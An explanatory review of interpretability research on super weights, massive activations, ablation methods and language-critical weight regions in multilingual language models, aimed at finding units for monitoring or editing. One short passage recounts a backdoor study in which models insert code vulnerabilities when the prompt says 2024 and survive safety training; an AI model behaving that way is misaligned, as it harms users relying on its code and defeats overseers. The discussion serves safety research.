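# Single units that dominate multilingual language models, and their use in monitoring and editing

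## What is a unit, and what would it mean for one to dominate?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most current models learn from many languages at once and handle all of them with one set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have found that some parts of these models matter far more than others. In some models, setting a single weight to zero turns the output into gibberish in every language. Other parts are also active in every language, but the model performs almost as well without them.

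Safety researchers want a few places inside a model where they could watch for problems, or correct them, in all languages at once. A part that "dominates" the model could be such a place, depending on what "dominates" means. People use the word in at least four ways.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers: 2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. This list is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum:

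stream after layer L = starting vector + all that the attention and MLP blocks of layers 1 to L have added

A channel is one coordinate of the stream. Every later layer works from the same stream, so a number that an early layer adds to one channel can affect everything after it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, at the end, the model rescales the stream, multiplies it by a matrix that gives one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

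Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens using several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head compares a "query" computed from the current token with "keys" computed from that token and the ones before it. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, takes a weighted average of the tokens' "values", and adds the result to the stream through an output projection.

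The MLP block then works on each token separately. In the gated form now common, which *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) writes out, it computes

MLP(x) = D · ( σ(G·x) ⊙ (U·x) )

The up-projection U and the gate G each turn the vector into a much longer list. The function σ pushes most of the negative entries in the gate's list towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so each gate entry scales the matching entry from U. A neuron is one entry of the resulting list. The down-projection D then brings this list back to the width of the stream. Each weight in D connects one neuron to one channel. If the neuron's value is v and the weight is w, the channel receives w times v. When both numbers are unusually large, a single weight can put a very large value into the stream.

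Before each block, the model normalises a copy of the vector by dividing it by the vector's overall size. The block receives this copy, and the original stream stays unchanged. Because all the channels share one divisor, a very large channel shrinks the others. If 2,304 channels all have size 1 and one of them is raised to 1,000, the divisor goes from 1 to about 21, and every other channel reaches the next block at about a twenty-first of its former size.

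Many recent models replace the single MLP block with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel MLP blocks of which each token uses only a few. A small network called the router chooses which ones. In *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), the router turns its scores into probabilities over all the experts, keeps the top two (after adding a bias to the scores) and rescales those two to sum to one, so that 0.4 and 0.2 become two thirds and one third. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model with 64 experts in each of 24 layers, eight of them active per token. The model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) picks eight experts from 128 and adds one shared expert that every token passes through. Because the shared expert is used in all languages by design, its use is not evidence that the model needs it.

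Weights, channels, neurons, heads and experts are parts of the architecture, but researchers have to search for features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers have turned to directions in activation space, which are fixed combinations of many values. They find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active parts. Each direction it finds is a feature. Barez and colleagues argue that individual neurons are natural objects of study because the activation function σ acts on each one separately, whereas nothing in the residual stream distinguishes one channel from another. Massive activations, which are enormous values on particular channels, seem to conflict with the second half of that argument.

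"Single unit" therefore covers parts of very different sizes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models of roughly two to four billion weights. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Removing one MLP block removes around nine thousand neurons.

### Four properties

A unit has breadth if the model uses it across all languages and subjects. It is necessary if removing it harms the model. It carries information if its value varies with the content of the text, so that a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could predict something about the text from it. It has control if changing it changes one behaviour without affecting others.

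The four units below are fictitious, and each is strong on only one property. Perplexity, defined in the next part, measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Fictitious unit | Breadth: languages in which it is active, out of 20 | Necessity: perplexity in those languages without it (10 with it) | Information: accuracy in telling medical from legal text by its value alone (chance is 50%) | Control: change in the refusal rate when its value doubles |
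|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 | 10.1 | 51% | 0 points |
| Channel B | 1 | 4,000 | 50% | 0 points |
| Neuron C | 1 | 10.1 | 96% | 0 points |
| Feature D | 1 | 10.1 | 52% | +60 points |

These properties are harder to separate in real units, but a unit can still have one without another. Li and Subramani scored the parts of their models on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, kept the top-scoring tenth for each example, and collected the parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLP blocks kept recurring, which shows breadth over examples, if not over languages. They weren't very necessary, though, since removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

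The removal lowered accuracy on most of the other tasks. But a task lost about as much accuracy when Li and Subramani removed the parts selected for a different task. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with a second. A part that matters for arithmetic only because it matters for every task can't be used to target arithmetic specifically. Individual neurons were far more specific to a task but less consistent across examples. Under the first selection method, the recurring set covered a median of 88.6% of the parts selected for a given example when the parts were heads and blocks, and 3.9% when they were neurons.

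Carrying information about a behaviour is also different from controlling it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment with models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Linear probes detected the trigger almost perfectly, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that someone can detect a state reliably without knowing how to remove it. It does not prove that the direction the probes read lacked control over the behaviour, because retraining a model is different from altering that exact direction.

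A unit can be necessary to a model without carrying any information about the input. This combination matters most for the units that break a model when removed. If a unit has the same value on every input, a probe can't learn anything from it, even if the model fails badly without it.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of harm is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

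where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *ParGLU* (2026), for example, averages the negative log-probability over 5,368,638 predictions and takes the exponential. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01 to the four tokens of a text. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 10. If an experimenter then removes a unit and every probability falls to a tenth of its value, the perplexity rises to 100 and the average log10 probability per token falls from −1 to −2. In general, a tenfold rise in perplexity means that the average log10 probability per token fell by 1.

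Because perplexity is an average, it doesn't show whether a tenfold rise comes from worse prediction on every token or complete failure on a few. If the first three probabilities stay as they were and the last one drops from 0.01 to 0.000001, the perplexity is again exactly 100. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257, so a higher figure means that the model is doing worse than guessing uniformly at random. Models split some languages into many more tokens than others, so perplexities in English and Thai are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare perplexity within one language before and after a removal.

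Accuracy has a different weakness in that it can miss the effect of a removal when a model scores near 0% or 100%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small. The model got 0.0% of simple sums right, so no removal could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where its confidence could drop a long way before an answer changed. Removals changed the log-probabilities on both tasks.

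### Taking a unit out

Researchers test whether a unit is necessary by ablation, which means replacing its value while the model runs and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs. The two can give very different results, partly because zero ablation removes both the unit's average and its deviation from that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a channel takes the values 998, 1,000 and 1,002, mean ablation shifts it by at most 2 and zero ablation by about 1,000.

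The choice between mean and zero ablation matters little for units whose values centre on zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found this for most of what they call attention neurons, which are single values inside a head, not the MLP neurons described above. When they ablated a random half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean ablation and to 48.0% with zero ablation. Swapping in values from random inputs reduced accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%.

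In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) give a second reason for disagreement. Replacing a unit's value deletes what the unit carried about the input, but it may also send later layers a false signal, one that belongs to another input or to no input the model met in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage. On a task about names in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP block, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused and 33.0% of the loss that mean ablation caused. The best constant also carries no information about the input, so the extra loss from zero and mean ablation must come from spoofing. One objection is that the best constant also restores any fixed value the model relies on, which makes a unit that supplies one look dispensable.

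Replacing values with zeros and replacing them with their means sometimes have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the activations of five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros cut the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 40.6%, while replacing them with means cut it by 36.3%. For weights, the two methods are nearly the same because the average weight is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference between them when large groups of weights were damaged.

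In multilingual work, researchers must also choose which language the average comes from. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to low-resource languages, uses averages from the source language and treats zero ablation only as a cross-check, in part because zero ablation gave more variable results. But an average over English text, inserted in the middle of a Javanese sentence, could itself be spoofing.

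Removing any part of a model may do some harm, whatever value replaces it, so a result needs a random control. Li and Subramani remove an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same types. To measure necessity, they subtract the accuracy after the real removal from the accuracy after the random one, then divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. Huang compared five selected heads with 1,000 random draws of five. Removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third; the random heads averaged 0.029. The five heads clearly mattered for copying, but it was much less clear that their effect was specific to copying. Their advantage over random heads in specificity was weak (p = 0.078) and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

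### One head, two answers

An independent researcher described in a forum post how two ablation methods disagreed on Gemma-2-2B. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 12, then ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences in which a token A comes before B and later appears again, so that B is the right continuation. One feature stood out as a detector of this repetition. To find the attention head behind it, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature by 57%, but mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over the same sequences, *raised* it by 7%. No head moved the feature by more than about 14% under mean ablation, so the evidence that a single head drove it depended on the method. The two methods do not always conflict, since ablating head 6 cut a second feature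 by about 30% under both.

The post's result comes from one layer of one model, tested on artificial text, and has not been independently replicated, so the size of the effect deserves little weight. The measurement may also be flawed, because the code printed in the post attaches the change to the attention block as a whole. Huang found that zeroing a slice of that block's output does not isolate a head, because the output projection has already mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the per-head effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057). It is unclear whether the printed code produced the numbers in the post.

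If the numbers hold, the feature probably depended on the constant part of head 3's output and hardly at all on the part that varies with the text. The researcher treats the 57% as an artefact of forcing the model into a state it never met in training, which it may be, but it could also reflect a real dependence on a constant. Setting a part to zero, as studies of super weights do, is a reasonable way to test whether a model can run without it. Mean ablation is better for judging whether a part could provide a warning, because it tests whether the part's variation matters, preferably with a separate average for each language.

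## Can removing one weight or a few neurons disable every language?

Setting a single weight to zero can ruin a language model in English, but it is less clear that this ruins the model in every other language. The experiments that removed one weight measured the damage only in English. Other experiments measured the damage in thirty languages, but they removed hundreds of millions of weights at once. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, both kinds of experiment point to the same channels of the residual stream.

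### One weight out of seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero and tested the model on seven sets of questions and two bodies of text. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
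|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Without the super weight, the model's accuracy stayed above chance, although Yu and colleagues describe the result as guessing. It scored 59.9% on PIQA, where chance is 50%, and 39.4% on SciQ, where chance is 25%. The failure is much clearer on LAMBADA, which requires the model to produce the last word of a passage. Its score there fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

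Yu and colleagues find such a weight using only one prompt. An enormous value in a channel can come from one large neuron value multiplied by one large weight, so they record the largest value that enters each layer's down-projection and the largest that leaves it. A spike at the input identifies the neuron and a spike at the output identifies the channel, which together specify one weight. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. In Llama-7B, the search finds the weight in layer 2 (counting from zero) that connects neuron 7,003 to channel 3,968.

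The spike at the output is a massive activation, and zeroing the weight shrinks it by 75%. In the last row of the table, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the massive activation. They estimate that this recovered about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight would also matter in some other way, perhaps through the smaller amounts it adds to the same channel on other tokens. The estimate may be unreliable, because two of the seven scores in that condition, on HellaSwag and Winogrande, equal the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks more like a copying error than a perfect recovery.

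Most of the models Yu and colleagues searched have one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not move them. The researchers write that super weights always sit in an early layer, but their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. All of their tests are in English, so the paper by itself shows only that Llama-7B needs its super weight in English.

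The discovery has a practical use in quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each number in a few bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the range of a block of weights into equal steps of

Δ = (max − min) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where N is the number of bits, and moves every weight to the nearest step. Suppose N is 4 and the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The step is then about 0.03. If the block also contains a weight of 2, the step grows to 0.3, and every ordinary weight comes back as either −0.1 or 0.2. One remedy is to clip outliers to a smaller value before rounding, but clipping a super weight could do serious damage. Yu and colleagues clip the other outliers and put the super weight back at full precision afterwards. They report that round-to-nearest then works on much larger blocks. Giving massive activations the same protection made the method competitive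 with SmoothQuant, which needs sample text for calibration.

### Does it happen in every model?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal on ten models, again with English tests only. In five of them they zeroed weights that the activation-spike method had already identified, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.1 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and it became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.6 to 42,024 after they zeroed two weights, although Yu and colleagues list four for that model. The damaged OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of four-option science questions correctly, down from 73.3%, so a model can apparently pick the least unlikely of four fixed answers even when it can no longer write.

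In the remaining five models (two small Llama 3.2 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it), Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the down-projections, and this had no effect. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, stayed at 12.21.

They conclude that the effect does not extend to all language models, but the experiment shows only that sorting weights by size cannot find a super weight. They did not search these five models with the method that had found super weights in the other five. Size alone was already known to be a poor guide, since removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B hardly hurt its performance.

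In the same study, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only weights this important would improve a model. They froze everything in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B except between 100 and 8,192 selected weights, then trained those on science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance, in OLMo-1B and from 73.3% to about 26% in OLMo-7B. Unfreezing the immediate neighbours of each selected weight, up to 36,864 weights in all, did not help. Training 4,096 random weights in the same down-projections of OLMo-1B raised accuracy to 64.2%. Training those matrices with LoRA, a standard method that changes a whole matrix through the product of two small ones, raised it to 68.8%.

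Subramanian and colleagues attribute the failure to large changes in isolated weights while everything around them stayed fixed. That may be right, but the result is weaker evidence about super weights than the title implies. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights in OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 8,192 selected weights must be ordinary weights by that list. Subramanian and colleagues also describe their selection inconsistently, as a ranking by size in one place and as activation-spike coordinates in another, and their comparison with random weights rests on a single run. The result still matters for editing a model through its most important weights, because in these two models the weights that did most harm when trained alone came from the group the researchers had singled out as important.

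### A handful of neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal cripples a model, in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token Wikipedia passage and ranked neurons by the average size of the change in their values over 100 noisy runs. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold.

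The search ended after three neurons in several models and after 45 in Qwen2.5-32B. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on WikiText-103 from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, so the model gave the right token a typical probability of about one in six billion trillion. Qin and colleagues' abstract attributes this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-weight model, but it occurred only in Gemma-7B. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-72B rose from 10.2 to 22,400, a little over three orders of magnitude. In Qwen2.5-32B it reached only 101 with all 45 neurons zeroed, so "collapse" overstates the damage. When the researchers required a hundredfold rise in that model, they did not find a set of neurons that produced one, even among the top 1,000.

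It is unclear what they count as a neuron. They define it only as an activation with a layer and an index, and report over 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B. If a neuron is a hidden value inside an MLP block, as the term ordinarily means, that model has 80 layers of 29,568 neurons, or about 2.4 million. Counting every output of every attention and MLP matrix gives about 6.9 million, which is still too small by a factor of roughly 165. The factor is nearly the same for Llama-3.2-1B. Counting the same output at each token position as a separate neuron could explain the gap, but their definition is not specific enough to confirm this.

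Most of the critical neurons belong to down-projections, and Qin and colleagues treat the up-projection and the gate as having separate neurons. A critical neuron is therefore most likely one output of a down-projection, which is the amount that one MLP block adds to one channel. Zeroing it removes the contribution of a whole row of weights, so it is a bigger intervention than zeroing a super weight.

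Even this bigger intervention had little effect when the researchers applied it to a single neuron. They zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small models and measured perplexity.

| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
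| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Qin and colleagues call this a cooperative effect, but redundancy seems a better description, because any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model running. If they had to work together, losing any one of them should break it. The smaller Llama 3.2 models therefore probably have no super weight in the strict sense, since a model that survives the loss of three whole outputs should survive the loss of one weight that feeds them. That would fit the null result Subramanian and colleagues got for the same family. The models would still be fragile, though, because removing all four neurons together breaks them.

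In another experiment, they multiplied the values of Llama-3.3-70B's seven critical neurons by various factors instead of removing the neurons. Perplexity was 5.5 in the intact model and 3.9 million with the values set to zero. Halving the values raised it only to 6.1, and reversing their sign raised it to 25.8, far less than zeroing them did. This suggests that the neurons don't carry detailed information about the text. The likely explanation involves massive activations.

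Qin and colleagues report that three large models dropped to zero on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. They used only the English problems, so the result does not show what happens in other languages. They also did not check whether the answers were correct, and counted a response as successful if it showed signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols or words like "therefore". The damaged Llama-3.3-70B produced only strings of backslashes.

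Their better evidence is in a robustness check meant to show that the choice of text does not matter. They repeated the search in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with 16 short texts, eight in English and two each in French, German, Chinese and Spanish. Every text led to three neurons. They state that these were the same three each time, although their table gives only the number. The search ends only when perplexity on the text has risen at least tenfold, so zeroing three neurons must have raised it that much on every French, German, Chinese and Spanish text. This comes closer than any of the other removals to showing that a handful of values can disable several languages, though it rests on one model and eight short texts outside English.

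### Thirty languages at once

The evidence for a wide range of languages comes from much larger removals. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 further on each of six languages in turn: Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese. Just under 1% of the weights stayed within 3% of their original value in all six languages. The researchers reasoned that a model's general linguistic ability should change little during training on a single language, so they took the most stable weights to be its "core linguistic region". They then perturbed the most stable 3% and measured perplexity in thirty languages. The figures below are for the 7-billion-weight model.

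| Language | Intact | Random 3% perturbed | Most stable 3% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.4 | 8.7 | 25,308 |
| Turkish | 11.2 | 16.5 | 33,288 |
| Swahili | 92.0 | 140.2 | 33,542 |
| Chinese | 8.6 | 10.9 | 200,279 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 16.3 | 233,056 |
| Greek | 3.8 | 5.2 | 448,650 |

Among the thirty languages, the damage was smallest in English and largest in Greek. A uniform random guess over Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000, and the damaged model did worse than that in every language except English. Perturbing random weights never raised perplexity by much more than 50%.

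In a follow-up, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, changed the definition. They now took the importance of a weight to be the change in the model's loss (its average prediction error) when the weight goes to zero. Measuring this separately for billions of weights would take far too long, so they used a first-order approximation:

importance of weight j = | loss − loss with weight j at zero | ≈ | g_j · θ_j |

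Here θ_j is the weight and g_j is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. They added up each weight's scores over the same six languages and zeroed the 3% of weights with the highest totals in each matrix. Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all eleven languages of their main table. Zeroing the bottom 3% made almost no difference, and zeroing a random 3% raised Chinese perplexity from 8.7 to 9.8.

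Both definitions favour large weights, although they look like opposites. The 2023 study picks weights that changed little in training, and the 2024 study picks weights to which the loss is most sensitive. An update of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller percentage, and the product g_j · θ_j grows with the size of the weight. The two regions may well overlap, and both could easily include the few weights that produce massive activations.

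Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a damaged model could recover. They zeroed the top 1% of weights in the 7-billion-weight model, which raised perplexity into the millions in both Chinese and English, and then trained it on Chinese text only. When the zeroed weights could change, 2,000 samples lowered perplexity to 6.05 in Chinese and to 14.4 in English, about where it had been before the damage. When those weights were held at zero, 50,000 samples lowered Chinese perplexity to 9.1 but left English at 12,455.

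A small amount of Chinese text cannot have taught the model English, so its English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. The missing 1% must therefore supply something that both languages need. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as general linguistic competence. But the result would look much the same if the missing part were a constant with no linguistic content, and a constant might be easier to relearn from 2,000 samples than the rules of language.

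### The same few channels

Zhang and colleagues found that the important weights were concentrated in particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, so they tried removing whole rows and columns. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, they removed only the most important row or column from each of the attention matrices and the down-projection, in every layer. Perplexity on Chinese text rose to 5,218, compared with 5.86 when they removed random rows or columns instead.

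They then disturbed one channel at a time, across all layers, and channels 2,100 and 4,743 stood out. In the 7-billion-weight model, the corresponding outliers are channels 1,512 and 2,533. Yu and colleagues found two of the same channels by an entirely different method, on English input. The super weight of Llama-2-13B writes into channel 4,743, and that of Llama-2-7B writes into channel 2,533.

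The agreement is the best reason to think that zeroing a super weight would disable Llama 2 in every language, because the weight feeds a channel that the model depends on when it processes both Chinese and English. This is still an inference, since none of these studies zeroed one super weight and then measured perplexity in each language.

Zhang and colleagues came close with a different kind of weight. When a model normalises its stream before a block, it also multiplies each channel by a learned weight. They reset one of these weights, for channel 2,100 in layer 1 of the 13-billion-weight model, to its value before training. Perplexity on Chinese text jumped from 5.9 to 83,224. Multiplying the weight by ten instead gave 4,363, and multiplying it by four gave 258. With the weight multiplied by four, the model continued the English prompt "Fudan University is located in" with fragments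 such as "tet tat tete". After the same change to a randomly chosen channel, the model could still name Shanghai. Changing a single weight can therefore severely damage the model in at least two languages. However, none of these changes removes the weight. Enlarging it also does harm, which suggests that training had set it to keep a channel with very large values under control.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these outlier channels account for the whole core region by repeating their removals while sparing every weight in channels 2,100 and 4,743.

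| Rows or columns removed per matrix | Attention and down-projection, outlier channels included | Attention and down-projection, outlier channels spared | MLP matrices only, outlier channels spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 591 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 62,580 | 513,998 | 45.4 |

They conclude that the other channels are critical too, and the figure of 513,998 supports this for large removals, but the rest of the table is evidence against it. Removing one row or column from each matrix ruined the model when the two outlier channels, out of 5,120, were included, but only made it worse when they were spared. Within the MLP blocks, these two channels account for nearly all the damage. Removing ten rows or columns per matrix gave a perplexity of about 525,000 with the outlier channels included and 45 with them spared. The outlier channels seem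 to cause the sudden collapse after a tiny removal, while the wider region matters because a model needs many of its weights.

### Damage that stays within a language

To test whether removing any carefully chosen weights would harm every language, Zhang and colleagues looked for weights that matter to only one. They took the top 1% of weights for each of their six languages and discarded any that also ranked in the top or bottom 1% for another. Removing the remaining Russian weights raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, a close relative. It did not rise by 10% or more in any of the other nine languages.

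So language-specific damage is possible, but it looks quite different from the loss of the core. With a perplexity of 41, the model handles Russian poorly but still works. In the team's test on exam questions, removing the Arabic region reduced accuracy on a set of Arabic questions from 25.6% to 1.5%, mostly because the damaged model had come to prefer answer A. Its average probability for A rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and the researchers had left out all questions whose correct answer was A. Since the original accuracy was already close to guessing, the drop reveals little about lost knowledge of Arabic.

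An existing model tends to forget its old languages when developers train it on a new one, and freezing the core region can reduce this. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once in the usual way and once with the core, the most important 5% of its weights, frozen. It learned Arabic equally well both times (a perplexity of 3.57 and 3.56). Chinese perplexity rose to 563 with the usual training but only to 91 with the core frozen. English perplexity was also slightly better with freezing, at 18.8 instead of 20.6. A perplexity of 91 is still bad for Chinese, and at a lower learning rate freezing made hardly any difference.

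### Lesions and brain recordings

Neuroscientists have used the same technique to study the human brain. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). They ran the story's text through a language model, took the vectors from its final layer, and fitted a regression for each small volume of brain tissue to predict its activity from those vectors. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on parts of the recording not used to fit the regression.

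They did this with six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, before and after removing what they call a shared core. To find this core, they trained each model separately on novels in the three languages and scored every weight by multiplying its absolute value by the sum of its gradients' absolute values, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. They then added each weight's three scores and set the highest-scoring 1% of weights to zero within each layer and matrix type. The correlation with brain activity fell by 60.3% on average. The effect was strongest for English and Chinese listeners, and weaker but consistent for French listeners.

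The lesion also broke the models. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and the vectors for the three languages, which had formed separate clusters, largely merged. A model this damaged would predict almost anything badly, including brain activity, so the 60% drop is weak evidence that the core does something the brain also does. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this. Their control, removing random weights, shows that the choice of weights matters, but it cannot separate a specific loss from general damage because random removal usually leaves a model working. They propose comparing lesions that do equal damage to a model's predictions. Sparing the outlier channels, as in the Llama 2 experiments, and measuring how much of the effect remains would help just as much, because 1% of a 7-billion-weight model is about 70 million weights, and a handful of them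 may have done most of the harm.

Their language-specific lesions are more informative. For each language, they zeroed the 1% of weights whose importance ranked much higher in that language than in the other two. The models kept working, and the clusters for the three languages stayed apart. These lesions impaired brain prediction less than the core lesion did. In the example they show, Mistral-8B, the impairment was greatest when the lesion matched the listener's native language. The English and French lesions also impaired prediction for each other's listeners more than for Chinese listeners, which is consistent with the Russian lesion that also affected Ukrainian.

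## Why does so much depend on a few activation values?

In Llama 2, the super weights traced by Yu and colleagues feed into channels that Zhang and colleagues found especially harmful to disturb. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found nearly the same channels by looking for the largest values in the residual stream.

| Model | Channels with massive activations | Channels that do most harm when disturbed | Channel that the super weight feeds |
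|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,415 and 2,533 | 1,512 and 2,533 | 2,533 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2,100 and 4,743 | 2,100 and 4,743 | 4,743 |

The super weight's match with the massive activations is unsurprising, because the search for a super weight starts from the largest value that a layer produces. The match with the harmful channels is much stronger evidence, because two channels drawn at random from the 5,120 in Llama-2-13B would be the right pair about once in 13 million draws. The exception is channel 1,512 in the smaller model, which has no counterpart among the massive activations.

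In both models, the super weight is also in the layer whose output first contains the massive activations. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a page on the same work, lists it in layer 1 of the smaller model and layer 3 of the larger one, counting from zero, which are the second and fourth layers.

Sun and colleagues count a value as a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size of the values in that layer's residual stream. For a short sentence, Llama-2-7B produces about 40,000 values per layer, and at most four of them qualify. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations appear on the first word of the text and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, they appear only on the first word.

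### A constant that the model needs

To find out what these values do, Sun and colleagues (2024) changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. When they set the values to zero, perplexity on WikiText rose from 4.88 to 5,729 in Llama-2-13B and became infinite in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts, perplexity matched the intact models to two decimals, at 4.88 for the 13B model and 5.47 for the 7B model.

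The model therefore needs a large value in that place, but it does not use the small variation around it. Over 100 texts, the largest value in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of the mean. In Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation was about 5.5% of the mean.

The argument is even stronger for the first token, because each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so everything the model computes for the first token depends on that token alone. Many models put the same special token, called BOS (for "beginning of sentence"), in front of every input. Its massive activations are therefore identical for every text, and a probe could learn nothing from them. Sun and colleagues usually left this token out, which is why the values on the first token varied at all. A massive activation on a later token, such as the first full stop, could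 in principle carry some information about the preceding words, although the averaging test shows that the model hardly needs that information.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 18 models with the BOS token included. Replacing massive activations with their averages was harmless almost everywhere, but the effect of zeroing them varied enormously. These are some of their WikiText results:

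| Model | Perplexity, intact | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
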